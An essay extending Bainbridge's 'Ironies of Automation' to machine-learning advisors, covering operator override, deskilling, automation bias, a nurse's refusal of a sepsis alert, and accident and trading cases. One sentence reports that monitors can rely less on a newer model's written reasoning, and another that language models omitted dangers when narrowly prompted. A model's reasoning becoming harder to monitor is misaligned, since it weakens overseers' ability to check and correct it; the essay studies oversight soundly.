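# Ironies of automation and the loss of the operator's ability to override

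## What a person needs in order to override an automatic system

Automation means that a device or system does, on its own, a job that a person used to do. This is roughly the definition in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard. A person usually stays on to watch the machine, approve what it proposes and take over when it goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest situations and takes away the practice and awareness they need to handle them. Her argument now extends to machine-learning software, which gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that an engineer wrote. Hospitals often use such software as an *advisor*, which recommends or flags something while a person makes the decision. To *override* a system is to reject its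 advice, or stop its action, and put one's own correct decision or control in its place. The practical question is whether we can rely on a person to do that on the rare occasions when it matters.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) reports that Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that staff have to treat quickly. Following protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician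 who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

According to an earlier account in Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), the woman received a slow infusion of fluids instead. The hospital would not discuss the case, so it is unclear which treatment she got, and the belief that the standard dose would have endangered her is Hart's own. Both accounts agree that he examined her, objected, was told by his superior to carry on, and prevailed only because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

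### Why the machine only advises

Engineers test conventional software against a written specification, but nobody writes down the behaviour that a machine learning system learns. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of an ISO and IEC technical report, notes that it is hard to explain why a learned function behaves as it does and hard to guarantee its performance. If the training data left out an important case, the model is wrong there, and more training on common cases can make it less accurate on rare but critical ones. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC), states that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Even if an AI advisor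 were right in 999 cases out of 1,000, its builders could not say where the next error would fall or promise that the figure would hold next year.

Engineers can use simpler equipment to limit what a model's output can do, an approach the nuclear regulators plainly favour. They can also let the model recommend and leave the decision to a person, and some safety guidance allows machine learning on roughly those terms. If someone can check the output before anyone acts on it, the regulators ask for a robust checking process. If nobody could check it within a reasonable time, either the model has to work properly or a more robust system has to compensate for its failures.

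The person who checks is now a *safety barrier*, meaning anything that an organisation relies on to stop a fault from causing harm. Barrier management is the practice of putting controls against major losses in place and making sure that they work. *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* (McLeod and Randle, 2017) describes it as common across nuclear power, oil and gas, and rail. According to *Human Factors in Barrier Thinking* (2015), a talk at a process-safety conference, human performance is the barrier that such industries rely on most widely, and human error is a significant threat to the other barriers.

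Naming a person is easy, though, and does little to show that they can override the system. Gan and Gan (2026) observe in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that including reviewers in a process diagram does not establish that they can still recognise the relevant errors. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), likewise holds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

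### What an override takes

Hart's refusal worked because several things were in place at once.

- He noticed. No second alarm warned him that the first one was leading to the wrong treatment. The cue was a catheter, and he had to look at the patient to see it.
- He knew the current state of things: low pressure, weak kidneys, and where a large dose of fluid would lead. Human-factors researchers call this *situation awareness*, knowing the state of a process, what it means and where it is heading.
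- Somebody had the skill to do better than the machine. Spotting a bad recommendation is only half of an override, and here the better treatment came from the physician.
- There was time, since the fluids were not yet running.
- Somebody had the authority to act, and somebody was willing to. Hart was willing, but his superior had told him to proceed. The physician could change the order.

Even this success took two people. If the doctor had been down the corridor, Hart might have been disciplined despite being right.

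Philosophers and lawyers have arrived at a similar list, starting from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions a person must meet to do that reliably. The person needs *causal power*, an action that changes the outcome; a broken stop button is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default. They need *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and the remedy. They need *self-control*, the ability to choose the right action and follow through, which includes keeping their attention on the job. Watching a fleet of driverless vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Lastly, they need *fitting intentions*, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of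 AI* (2025) adopts the four conditions and adds that designers can do little about bad intentions but can at least make the job one that people find worth doing.

Epistemic access in that scheme includes noticing, knowing the current state, and much of what is ordinarily called skill. Separating them is useful here because automation damages them in different ways, and a person can lose one while keeping the others.

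Hart's case was also fairly easy because he had evidence that did not come from the computer. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher, told Scientific American that models mostly analyse electronic records, while staff can also see how a patient walks and answers questions. A control-room operator has less independent evidence, because the plant is behind walls and the operator knows it through instruments, which may well be the same ones that feed the advisor. With conventional equipment, reactor operators can usually spot odd behaviour easily, because they can memorise the logic circuits and compare one channel with another. The three nuclear regulators note that many AI systems offer no comparable check, because the user gets little information about how an input led to an output.

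How often the advisor is wrong also matters, because people who use one that is nearly always right have almost no occasion to disagree with it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false positives. The false alerts are tiresome, but the staff there are unlikely to forget that an alert can be mistaken.

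Overriding a system can also make things worse. The technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted warns that a human supervisor sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can add new risks. Its example is a driver who takes the wheel from an automated car because they haven't noticed black ice and don't understand why the car is driving so carefully. Sterz and colleagues cite the same pattern in research on decision aids, where people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, reject accurate output. Frequent overrides therefore don't show that human supervision is an effective barrier, since people need to reject the wrong advice and leave the rest alone.

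### Four ways of losing the ability

Writers on automation often speak of people "losing their edge", as if that were one thing. It is at least four.

Loss of situation awareness sets in the fastest. Someone who watches a process instead of controlling it can fall behind events, which researchers call being *out of the loop*. This can happen within a single shift, even to an expert whose skills are intact. Better displays, a proper briefing, or a few minutes to catch up can restore awareness quickly, and enough involvement in the task can prevent the loss.

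*Deskilling* happens more slowly. An operator's skill declines because the machine now does the work that kept it fresh. A display can't restore the skill when it is needed, because the operator lacks practice, which has to come beforehand.

A newcomer who learns the job with the machine already running may never acquire the skill to do it unaided. Such people need the original training rather than a refresher, perhaps including the tedious cases that the machine now handles. As experienced staff retire, these newcomers make up more of the workforce, so an organisation can lose its reserve of unaided skill even if no individual's skill declines.

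Another obstacle is *deference*, where the person could have caught the error but went along with the machine. Its two main forms are *complacency*, which is checking a machine less often than its reliability warrants, and *automation bias*, which is following its wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Researchers cannot infer complacency from a single missed error, because checking a very reliable machine only occasionally may be sensible. Plausible remedies involve changing how and when the advice appears, how much time people have, and what happens to them when they object, while hours of unaided practice might not help.

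The four faults can make one another worse. A complacent operator stops looking at the instruments and so loses track of the process, and a clinician who suspects that her own judgement has declined has a better reason to defer. But the faults are distinct, and the usual evidence makes them hard to tell apart. When a reviewer approves a recommendation that a competent person would have rejected, one way to find out why is to switch the machine off and give her fresh cases, with full information and no time pressure. If she handles them well, she has the skill, and the problem was awareness or deference. Stopping the task midway and asking her what the process is doing would help to separate those two. If she handles them badly, one needs to know how she performed before the machine arrived, and no such record exists for someone who has never worked without it.

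Few studies do all of this. An experiment that gives people wrong advice and counts how many follow it mostly measures deference. Withdrawing the tool after a year of use measures *unaided performance*, how well people do the task without the tool, but does not explain any decline. Gan and Gan distinguish between an expert who has not followed the situation, a reviewer who defers, and a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated. They do not accept experiments on learning with AI as estimates of how existing skill decays. They also point out that a person may perform better with a tool today while learning less from the work, which a single measurement taken with the tool present cannot reveal.

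### Stages of automation, advisors and controllers

How exposed a person is to these losses plausibly depends on which parts of the job the machine has taken. The standard way to describe that comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, who argued that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them. They divided a task into four stages, any of which a machine can take over. A hypothetical sepsis system that grew one stage at a time would look like this:

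| Stage | What the machine does | What is left for the nurse or doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collects vital signs and laboratory results and highlights the abnormal ones | Working out what they mean |
| Analysing it | Combines them into an estimate of the risk of sepsis | Deciding on a treatment |
| Choosing an action | Recommends a dose of fluids | Accepting or rejecting the recommendation, then giving the treatment |
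| Carrying it out | Runs the infusion pump | Watching, and stopping the pump if need be |

Within a stage, the machine can do more or less of the work. When choosing an action, for instance, it might offer a menu of options, pick one and go ahead unless a person vetoes it, or go ahead without asking. The *degree of automation* is higher when the machine takes over a later stage, and higher when it does a given stage more fully. Systems can be ranked by degree, but nobody can say that one is twice as automated as another, and some pairs can't be ranked. For example, a machine that makes the whole diagnosis but takes no part in treatment does not clearly rank above or below one that helps a little with both.

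A *controller* carries out its own decisions, whereas an advisor stops before that last stage. EASA makes nearly the same distinction in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning in aviation. At Level 1, the human user makes every decision with the system's support and performs every action. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions automatically, while the user keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. The draft EASA released for comment in June 2026 also covers Level 3, advanced automation, where the user may be at a remote site or not present during the operation.

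To override a controller, a person has to interrupt an action already under way, which continues if they do nothing. With an advisor, nothing happens until the person acts. This is not necessarily safer, because an advisor can also fail by not issuing a warning. The person then has no advice to reject and has to detect the problem through their own monitoring.

People may also be dealing with a different kind of system than the equipment's label suggests. The alert in Hart's hospital provided analysis by flagging possible sepsis. The protocol then attached a treatment to the flag, and the charge nurse made that treatment an order, so declining it at the bedside meant disobeying a superior.

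## Bainbridge's argument of 1983, step by step

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mostly about controllers, such as those that run a chemical plant or a power station, and made only a few remarks about advisors near the end. The five-page paper reports no experiment of her own. She applied what psychologists and engineers already knew about skill, memory and attention to someone whose job is to wait for trouble. She used "irony" to mean a situation that turns out the opposite of what one would expect.

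### What the designer leaves to the operator

The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to get rid of them. One problem is that designers make mistakes too. Bainbridge thought their errors could be a major source of operating problems, but she couldn't say how major, because the people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them. Some kinds of error get reported more readily than others, and people may disagree about where an error came from.

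Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, describe an accident involving a small airliner that left Los Angeles in March 1979. The airliner had a device that sensed a loss of engine power during take-off and feathered the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow. The designers included it to keep pilots from shutting down the wrong engine in a hurry. A hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device feathered the propeller on the right-hand engine, which had lost no power. This prompted the crew to make the error the device was meant to prevent. They shut down the left-hand engine, the only one still driving the plane, and the plane came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

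The designer also automates only what he or she can work out how to automate, and the operator gets the rest, whether or not people are good at it. Bainbridge called these leftover tasks an arbitrary collection, and suspected that designers often gave little thought to helping operators do them. The tasks are to monitor the automatic system and, if it fails, to take over or call somebody more experienced who can.

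### Taking over

Suppose an operator has to raise the temperature of a vessel to a new steady level. An experienced operator gets it there quickly and smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it overshoot, drop too far and swing around the target. The experienced operator knows how the process responds and can make the right adjustment without waiting to see the result, which engineers call open-loop control. This requires a fine sense of how much to adjust and when, which Bainbridge argued is especially likely to fade without use. An operator who was once good at the job but has spent years watching a machine do it may therefore be inexperienced again.

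An operator who makes the process oscillate has to wait for feedback, and then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last correction. Damping the oscillations adds to their workload. Something has probably already gone wrong by the time an operator takes over, so they need to take unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that a person taking over needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

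The evidence that pilots' skills faded in this way was thin at the time. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident or incident in which investigators had cited lost flying proficiency. Their evidence came from pilot trainers. Copilots on wide-body jets with sophisticated autopilots often moved on to become captains of simpler aircraft, and trainers noticed that some had lost skill. One training manager had doubled part of the training time for such copilots, although he complained of "inactivity or complacency", not clumsy flying. The trainers also thought they had solved the problem by asking copilots to switch off the automatic systems for a while before the move. If they were right, the loss was real but fairly easy to reverse. Wiener and Curry left open how fast manual skills decay and whether periodic practice prevents it.

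An operator who takes over must work out what is wrong as well as control the aircraft or process by hand. If the fault is unfamiliar, the operator has to devise a strategy from knowledge of how the process behaves. Bainbridge saw two difficulties with this. First, people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. She invited readers to think of a school subject in which they had passed an exam and which they had not thought about since. Second, people build this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing whether it worked. Operators who are taught theory in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it.

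Veterans are therefore prone to deskilling, and newcomers may never acquire the knowledge at all. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of the day, and in a single sentence Bainbridge noted "some concern" that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. She offered no data for this. If the concern is justified, an automated plant's early safety record is a poor guide to its later one.

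Even an operator with all the old skill and knowledge needs what Bainbridge called working storage, which is close to situation awareness. She argued that operators carry in their heads the results of earlier predictions and decisions, including what they intend to do next, rather than raw readings, and that these results take time to build up. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds has no such period and must decide on minimal information. The 15 to 30 minutes describes a habit at shift change and doesn't measure how long a safe takeover requires.

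### Watching for trouble

Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950, to argue that when very little happens, even highly motivated people cannot keep watch effectively for more than about half an hour. She concluded that it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely abnormalities, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers had traditionally made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

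The phrase "humanly impossible" overstates the evidence. Wiener and Curry observed that in most vigilance experiments people had to detect something simple, such as a light, whereas a pilot checking the fuel has to work out whether 40 gallons will last half an hour at 100 gallons an hour. They considered it an open question whether people also get worse at this sort of monitoring over time.

An automatic system can make monitoring harder by compensating for a fault as it develops. The readings stay normal until the controller can no longer correct for the fault, and by then the operator may have little chance of recovery. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Wiener and Curry mention a Boeing 707 that lost 30,000 feet over the Atlantic. Its autopilot disengaged while it was cruising at 36,000 feet, so gently that the aircraft was in a steep spiral before the crew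 acted.

Bainbridge called monitoring an automatic controller an impossible task, and closer attention would not solve the problem. A company installs the controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person can, using more factors and more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why it should rely on that judgement here.

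This argument applies more strongly to repeating the computer's reasoning than to checking its results. Someone who cannot find the shortest route through fifty towns can still see that a proposed route misses one. Similarly, an operator may be unable to calculate the best fuel mixture but still know that the vessel is too hot. How much a person can supervise therefore depends on whether the errors that matter leave signs the person can recognise without redoing the computer's work.

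### How one would test it

Bainbridge drew from this what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. When alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice in controlling and thinking about the process in their daily work, but they get almost none if they rarely have to intervene.

The steps are claims of different kinds, and different findings would count against them.

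| Step | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The designer automates what can be automated and leaves the operator the rest | Largely logical, with an empirical claim that the rest gets little thought | Plants whose designers chose the remaining tasks to suit people and supported them well |
| Manual skill fades without use | Empirical | Long-serving monitors who control the process by hand as smoothly as they once did |
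| Knowledge needs frequent use, and people build it only by acting and seeing results | Empirical | Staff with classroom training alone who diagnose unfamiliar faults as well as people who have run the plant |
| Later generations will lack the skills of the first monitors | Prediction | Operators who never worked by hand and recover from the same failures as well as their predecessors |
| Awareness of the process takes time to build | Empirical | Monitors who, at a sudden takeover, know the state of the process as well as people who were already controlling it |
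| People cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour | Empirical | People who detect rare faults as reliably at the end of a shift as at the start, without alarms |
| Nobody can check in real time the decisions that a computer makes better | Logical | Tasks where people could not produce the right decision in time but reliably spot a wrong one |
| The most successful systems may need the most training | Prediction | Very reliable systems whose operators handle the rare failure well after little training |

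Most of Bainbridge's empirical claims are matters of degree, but she gave hardly any rates. Skill loss, for example, is a serious problem for an airline if it takes three months, but barely a problem if it takes thirty years. Her claim about training is also hard to refute with a single case because it includes the word "may".

### Where the problem is worst

Bainbridge thought the loss of operator skill mattered more in some automated processes than in others. If operators can stop a process simply and cheaply, she thought it should shut down automatically when something goes wrong, so that little depends on their skill. If the process can go without intervention for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is workable too. But some failures develop within seconds and without warning, as in her example of a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, and even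 an operator who had been in full control would respond too late. Such a plant needs a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build it.

The hard cases lie between these. An aircraft in the air can't be switched off, so someone or something has to stabilise it, and a person who is ready may have just enough time to affect the outcome. Bainbridge thought that thoroughly drilled responses could gain time in such cases. Her argument is strongest here, because the operator needs manual skill and an up-to-date grasp of the system's state at short notice and has no chance to rebuild either.

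Bainbridge ended by noting that people can be "impressive problem solvers" when they work without time pressure, and that the difficulty is that they perform worse under it. Someone with an hour to decide can catch up on the situation, look things up and ask a colleague. Much of the argument is weaker in that case, though an hour isn't enough to learn a process they never understood.

She also reported evidence that automation can help in an emergency. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot said they planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. They said they planned more when the emergency was in the aircraft itself, and the researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed them to think. An automatic system that still works can be a great help when something else breaks. The ironies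 mainly concern what happens when the automatic system itself fails or reaches its limits.

### Three Mile Island, Rasmussen and the cockpit

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a relief valve stuck open and the operators failed to recognise it. Barry Strauch, who investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, wrote in his 2017 tribute to Bainbridge, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, that the finding of operator error led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing operators from such systems altogether. Bainbridge cites no specific accident, but her opening description of the designer fits that view, and Strauch counts her among the writers who explained why removing the operator would make matters worse.

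He thinks the strongest influence on Bainbridge was probably Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial control. *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record* (Rasmussen, 1969) starts from the premise that a designer cannot foresee every condition in a plant and must sometimes rely on an intelligent operator. Engineers in the 1960s often modelled the operator instead as a servomechanism, a part with predictable behaviour. Rasmussen reviewed 29 serious accidents at nuclear facilities, reported between 1959 and 1965. He judged that in nearly all of them the operators could have chosen and carried out the right action if they had known the actual state of the system. Very few had unfolded too fast for anyone to intervene.

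This partly supports Bainbridge's emphasis on awareness. Most of the accidents began during unusual work such as maintenance, experiments or first start-up. They show that people struggle to identify an abnormal state, but not that long spells of passive monitoring were the reason. Rasmussen warned that the cases were few and that he was relying on subjective judgement.

Rasmussen (1983), in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols*, set out a distinction that Bainbridge had already taken from his earlier work. People act from practised skill, from rules learned for familiar situations, or, when no rule fits, from an understanding of how the system works. An operator who takes over in a novel emergency may need that understanding and the practised skill at once. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-risk Industrial Systems*,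 argued that decisions should be divided carefully among designer, operator and automatic system, and that designers should not try to plan every response ever more completely in advance.

Wiener and Curry had already raised several of Bainbridge's concerns in 1980, including skill loss, poor monitoring and the effect of automation on how pilots felt about their jobs. They were more guarded than she was and posed many of these concerns as research questions. They also gave more space to the benefits, such as the dramatic fall in crashes into the ground after Congress required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots of the danger, despite its frequent false alarms.

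Wiener and Curry had a different hunch about reliability from Bainbridge's. They reasoned that very unreliable equipment keeps operators alert and very reliable equipment rarely needs them, so the insidious case might be equipment that works well enough to win people's trust but still fails from time to time. Bainbridge was concerned with how well operators handle a failure, whereas Wiener and Curry's idea also involves how often failures happen, and both can be right. For example, a hypothetical system that fails every twenty years, with out-of-practice operators who mishandle nine failures in ten, has about one mishandled failure every 22 years. Another that fails every year, with operators who mishandle half the failures, has one every two years, so the first system is much safer even though its operators are worse.

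### Thirty years on

Strauch found that some 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge by late 2016, compared with 564 for Wiener and Curry. He attributes the difference partly to Bainbridge writing about automated systems in general, while Wiener and Curry wrote only about aviation.

Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, looked at case studies from three fields that depend on complex technology. They concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. They also found a new irony in cloud computing, where computing power had become so cheap that developers could bypass company procedures and end up with less dependable systems. They acknowledged that they could not determine from published cases how widespread these ironies were.

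The following year Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, applied the argument to high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. A person needs 150 to 200 milliseconds to respond to a simple light or sound. A trade could take as little as ten microseconds, so a system could make some 15,000 to 20,000 more trades before the trader reacted. Bainbridge's claim that nobody can check a computer's decisions in real time is true here. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before it stopped its new software. That was ample time for a person to react, but the firm still had to notice the error and locate it.

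Trading also supports Bainbridge's point about shutting down. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes. Baxter and Cartlidge report that prices steadied only after an automatic mechanism at a Chicago exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. No trader could have diagnosed the crash in that time, but nobody had to, because the market could pause briefly with little harm.

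Strauch concluded that the ironies were unresolved and would probably stay so, because no developer can promise a flawless system and the public will want a human on hand. His main evidence is a series of accidents that match passages in Bainbridge's paper, some of them closely. These accidents show that the failures she described do occur, but not how often, since he chose them because people had failed, and a successful takeover seldom leads to a published investigation.

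Strauch also conceded that the systems had become safer. In 1983 two or three major air transport accidents a year were common in the United States, and when he wrote, the last fatal crash of a commercial jet there had been in 2013. He credited this partly to better training and procedures and partly to more reliable equipment, including automatic warnings. The improvement does not contradict Bainbridge's argument, because she did not claim that automation makes flying more dangerous overall. As the two invented systems show, failures can become rarer faster than operators get worse at handling them, so we cannot infer from the falling accident rate whether pilots have got worse.

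### Is human variability the problem?

Two safety researchers, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), make a more fundamental complaint in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. Human factors, Bainbridge's own field, studies how people work with equipment. They argue that it borrowed from engineering the idea of the person as a component, and a poor one. When people do a job differently from one occasion to the next, the field therefore treats this variability as a fault that training, procedures, design or automation should remove. Yet variability also helps people cope with situations the designer did not foresee. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams whose new monitoring system did not let them follow rapid changes in a patient's blood pressure. The teams devised an elaborate way to reconfigure the screen before every operation, and came to call the result the "normal" screen.

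This criticism mostly does not apply to Bainbridge. She begins by attributing to the designer the belief that operators are unreliable and should be removed, and then attacks it. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker say she did not explicitly address the "substitution principle", the assumption that a machine can replace a person without changing anything else. She doesn't use the term, but she argues that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder, which can't be true if the principle holds. Hollnagel and Dekker also offer no evidence against her claims about fading skill, memory or attention.

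The objection has more force against her picture of operators' daily work, which she treats largely as watching. If they are constantly adjusting, working around problems and improvising, they are getting practice that the official job description leaves out, and their skills may hold up better than she feared. Her own paper contains a hint of this. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to stay for the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Wiener and Curry likewise noticed that many airline crews regularly turned off the autopilot to maintain their flying skills. A researcher who relied only on the official procedures would miss this practice and might attribute the operators' good performance to their training course.

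Rasmussen had already found some of the risks of improvisation in accident reports. In about a third of his nuclear cases, someone's failure to follow a prescribed procedure played an important part. Often the procedure guarded against a rare danger and was a nuisance on normal days, so operators were likely to "improve" it in ways that reduced the safety margin. But he also wrote that the operator's capacity to adapt was one of the reasons for having an operator in the plant. He wanted to give operators better information about the state of the plant before anyone resorted to stricter rules.

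## The argument applied to advisors that are usually right

Bainbridge devoted only a short paragraph to computer advice. She saw no point in a computer telling an operator exactly what to do, because a machine could carry out the instruction more reliably. Advice can also leave the person something to decide, for example by suggesting what caused a fault or which actions are available. She wrote that people following advice react more slowly and less smoothly than if they had worked out the sequence of actions themselves, and that they get no practice in being "intelligent".

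Slowness matters mainly in a cockpit or control room. A doctor reading a scan can usually spare a few seconds. Lack of practice matters in all three settings, and its effects can build up over years.

She also mentioned a study by A. R. Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work. Anyone who buys an advisor to save labour has this problem, since it saves time only if reviewers stop doing some of the work. Reviewers who work through every case before they look at the advice keep their skill but save no time.

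### What the person keeps and what they lose

Parts of Bainbridge's argument are weaker for advisors, because the person still sees every case and makes every decision. Her operator had to take over a process that had been running on its own, whereas a radiologist can read each scan from the beginning. A surgeon whose software only suggests where to cut still does the cutting, and so keeps practising the hand skills. The research on vigilance also applies only in part. Reviewers have a steady flow of cases to work on, unlike someone watching a dial that never moves, but the bad advice they have to catch may be very rare.

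People whose advisor is usually right no longer need to form a judgement first. The engineer Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, extended Bainbridge's argument to AI in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She writes that people tend to anchor on a system's recommendation and then look for information that agrees or disagrees with it, so their decision is not independent of the machine's. They also learn less from the outcome. A doctor who diagnoses alone sometimes finds out later that they were wrong, but one who agreed with an advisor's correct diagnosis can't tell whether they would have reached it unaided.

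Bainbridge thought that people build working knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. This step of her argument applies almost unchanged to advisors that are usually right, as does her concern about newcomers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that people who hand tasks to AI agents may never develop the skills they would need to step in. They add that experts also over-rely on AI, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer works in an unfamiliar language.

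Someone who evaluates a hundred recommendations a week may learn little about what a wrong one looks like if nearly all of them are correct, because they are mostly practising agreement. This weakens the reply that the job has changed and each evaluation is practice at the new one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes such a change, from producing content to evaluating it, and treats evaluation as a competence in its own right.

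Bainbridge's "impossible task" of checking a computer that decides better than its supervisor is easier when the reviewer can spend an hour on a case, but the problem remains. If a hospital bought an advisor because it diagnoses better than the staff, staff who disagree with it need some reason to think that they are right this time. The nurse Adam Hart had such a reason because he had seen the catheter. A reviewer who has only the file that the advisor has already processed will less often have one.

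### What machine learning adds

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also thought that if people must supervise a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if another method would work better. Otherwise someone who disagrees with a decision can't trace back through the steps to see how far they agree. Machine-learning advisors tend to fail in ways that aren't obvious and to reach decisions in ways that people can't follow.

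A wrong recommendation usually has the same format and confident tone as a right one. Endsley notes that people normally judge information by cues such as its source, its age and whether other data conflict with it, and that a chatbot's fluent answer hides these cues. Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is nothing on the page to doubt. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, assembled 64 written radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated danger such as air trapped under pressure in the chest. When asked to report all significant findings, four language models mentioned the danger almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. These are older models, and one flagship model in the wider study kept reporting such dangers, so the figures can't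 be generalized to every current system. But a doctor who asked these models only about the nodule could have received a competent answer with no hint that anything was missing.

The reasoning is also hard to trace. Endsley points out that even a system's developers often don't know which features of a situation it relies on. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitors can rely on this text less with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor.

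An advisor's reliability also varies with the type of case. An advisor that is right 99 times in 100 might be flawless on ordinary cases and wrong on half of an unusual 2%. A reviewer can therefore infer very little from the average about how reliable the advice is for an unusual patient. Endsley adds that a learning system can change over time, so what a user has learned from experience about its weak spots may go out of date without the user knowing.

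She groups the difficulties under five ironies. One of them, that AI is still not very intelligent, has dated. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports on a Harvard-led study in which an OpenAI model matched or outperformed well-trained physicians on demanding diagnostic tests. The other four ironies would get worse as AI improves:

- The more intelligent and adaptive the AI, the less people understand it.
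- The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings.
- The more intelligent it is, the more obscure it is, and the less able people are to tell what its limits and biases are and when to use it.
- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it.

The irony about compensation rests partly on Endsley's earlier review of 37 studies, which found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they were. She also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed autopilot improved their situation awareness and 45% reported more complacency. People who can't tell when they are badly informed don't know when to look harder.

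But Tesla drivers supervise a controller in a moving car, which differs from reviewing a recommendation at a desk. The four ironies are also trends without measured rates, and good design could slow or reverse some of them. A more capable advisor might state its confidence and its sources, as Endsley recommends. She cites two meta-analyses in which people's awareness improved when a system's workings were visible. The stakes also differ. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, she says that people can live with a bad film recommendation and that the problems start in high-risk industrial settings.

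The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons why people follow wrong advice. They overlook signs of error, or they believe that the system's judgement is better than their own. Fluent advice gives them fewer signs to notice. If the advisor has an excellent record, their belief in its better judgement is usually correct, so it is hard to train them out of that belief.

### A worked example

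Suppose a reviewer sees 100 cases a week with the help of an advisor, and the hospital then replaces the advisor with a better one. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the drop in the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer catches.

| | Old advisor, practised reviewer | New advisor, unpractised reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
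| Chances to reject bad advice | One a week | One in ten weeks |
| Share of wrong recommendations caught | 80% | 30% |
| Errors let through, normal conditions | 2 per 1,000 cases | 0.7 per 1,000 cases |
| Errors let through if half the advice is wrong | 10% of cases | 35% of cases |

In normal conditions, patients are better off with the new advisor even though the reviewer has become much worse at catching errors. A hospital that tracked only its overall error rate would see an improvement and might conclude that its reviewers were doing well. The decline would also be hard to detect in routine work, because the new advisor gives the reviewer only about five errors a year to catch.

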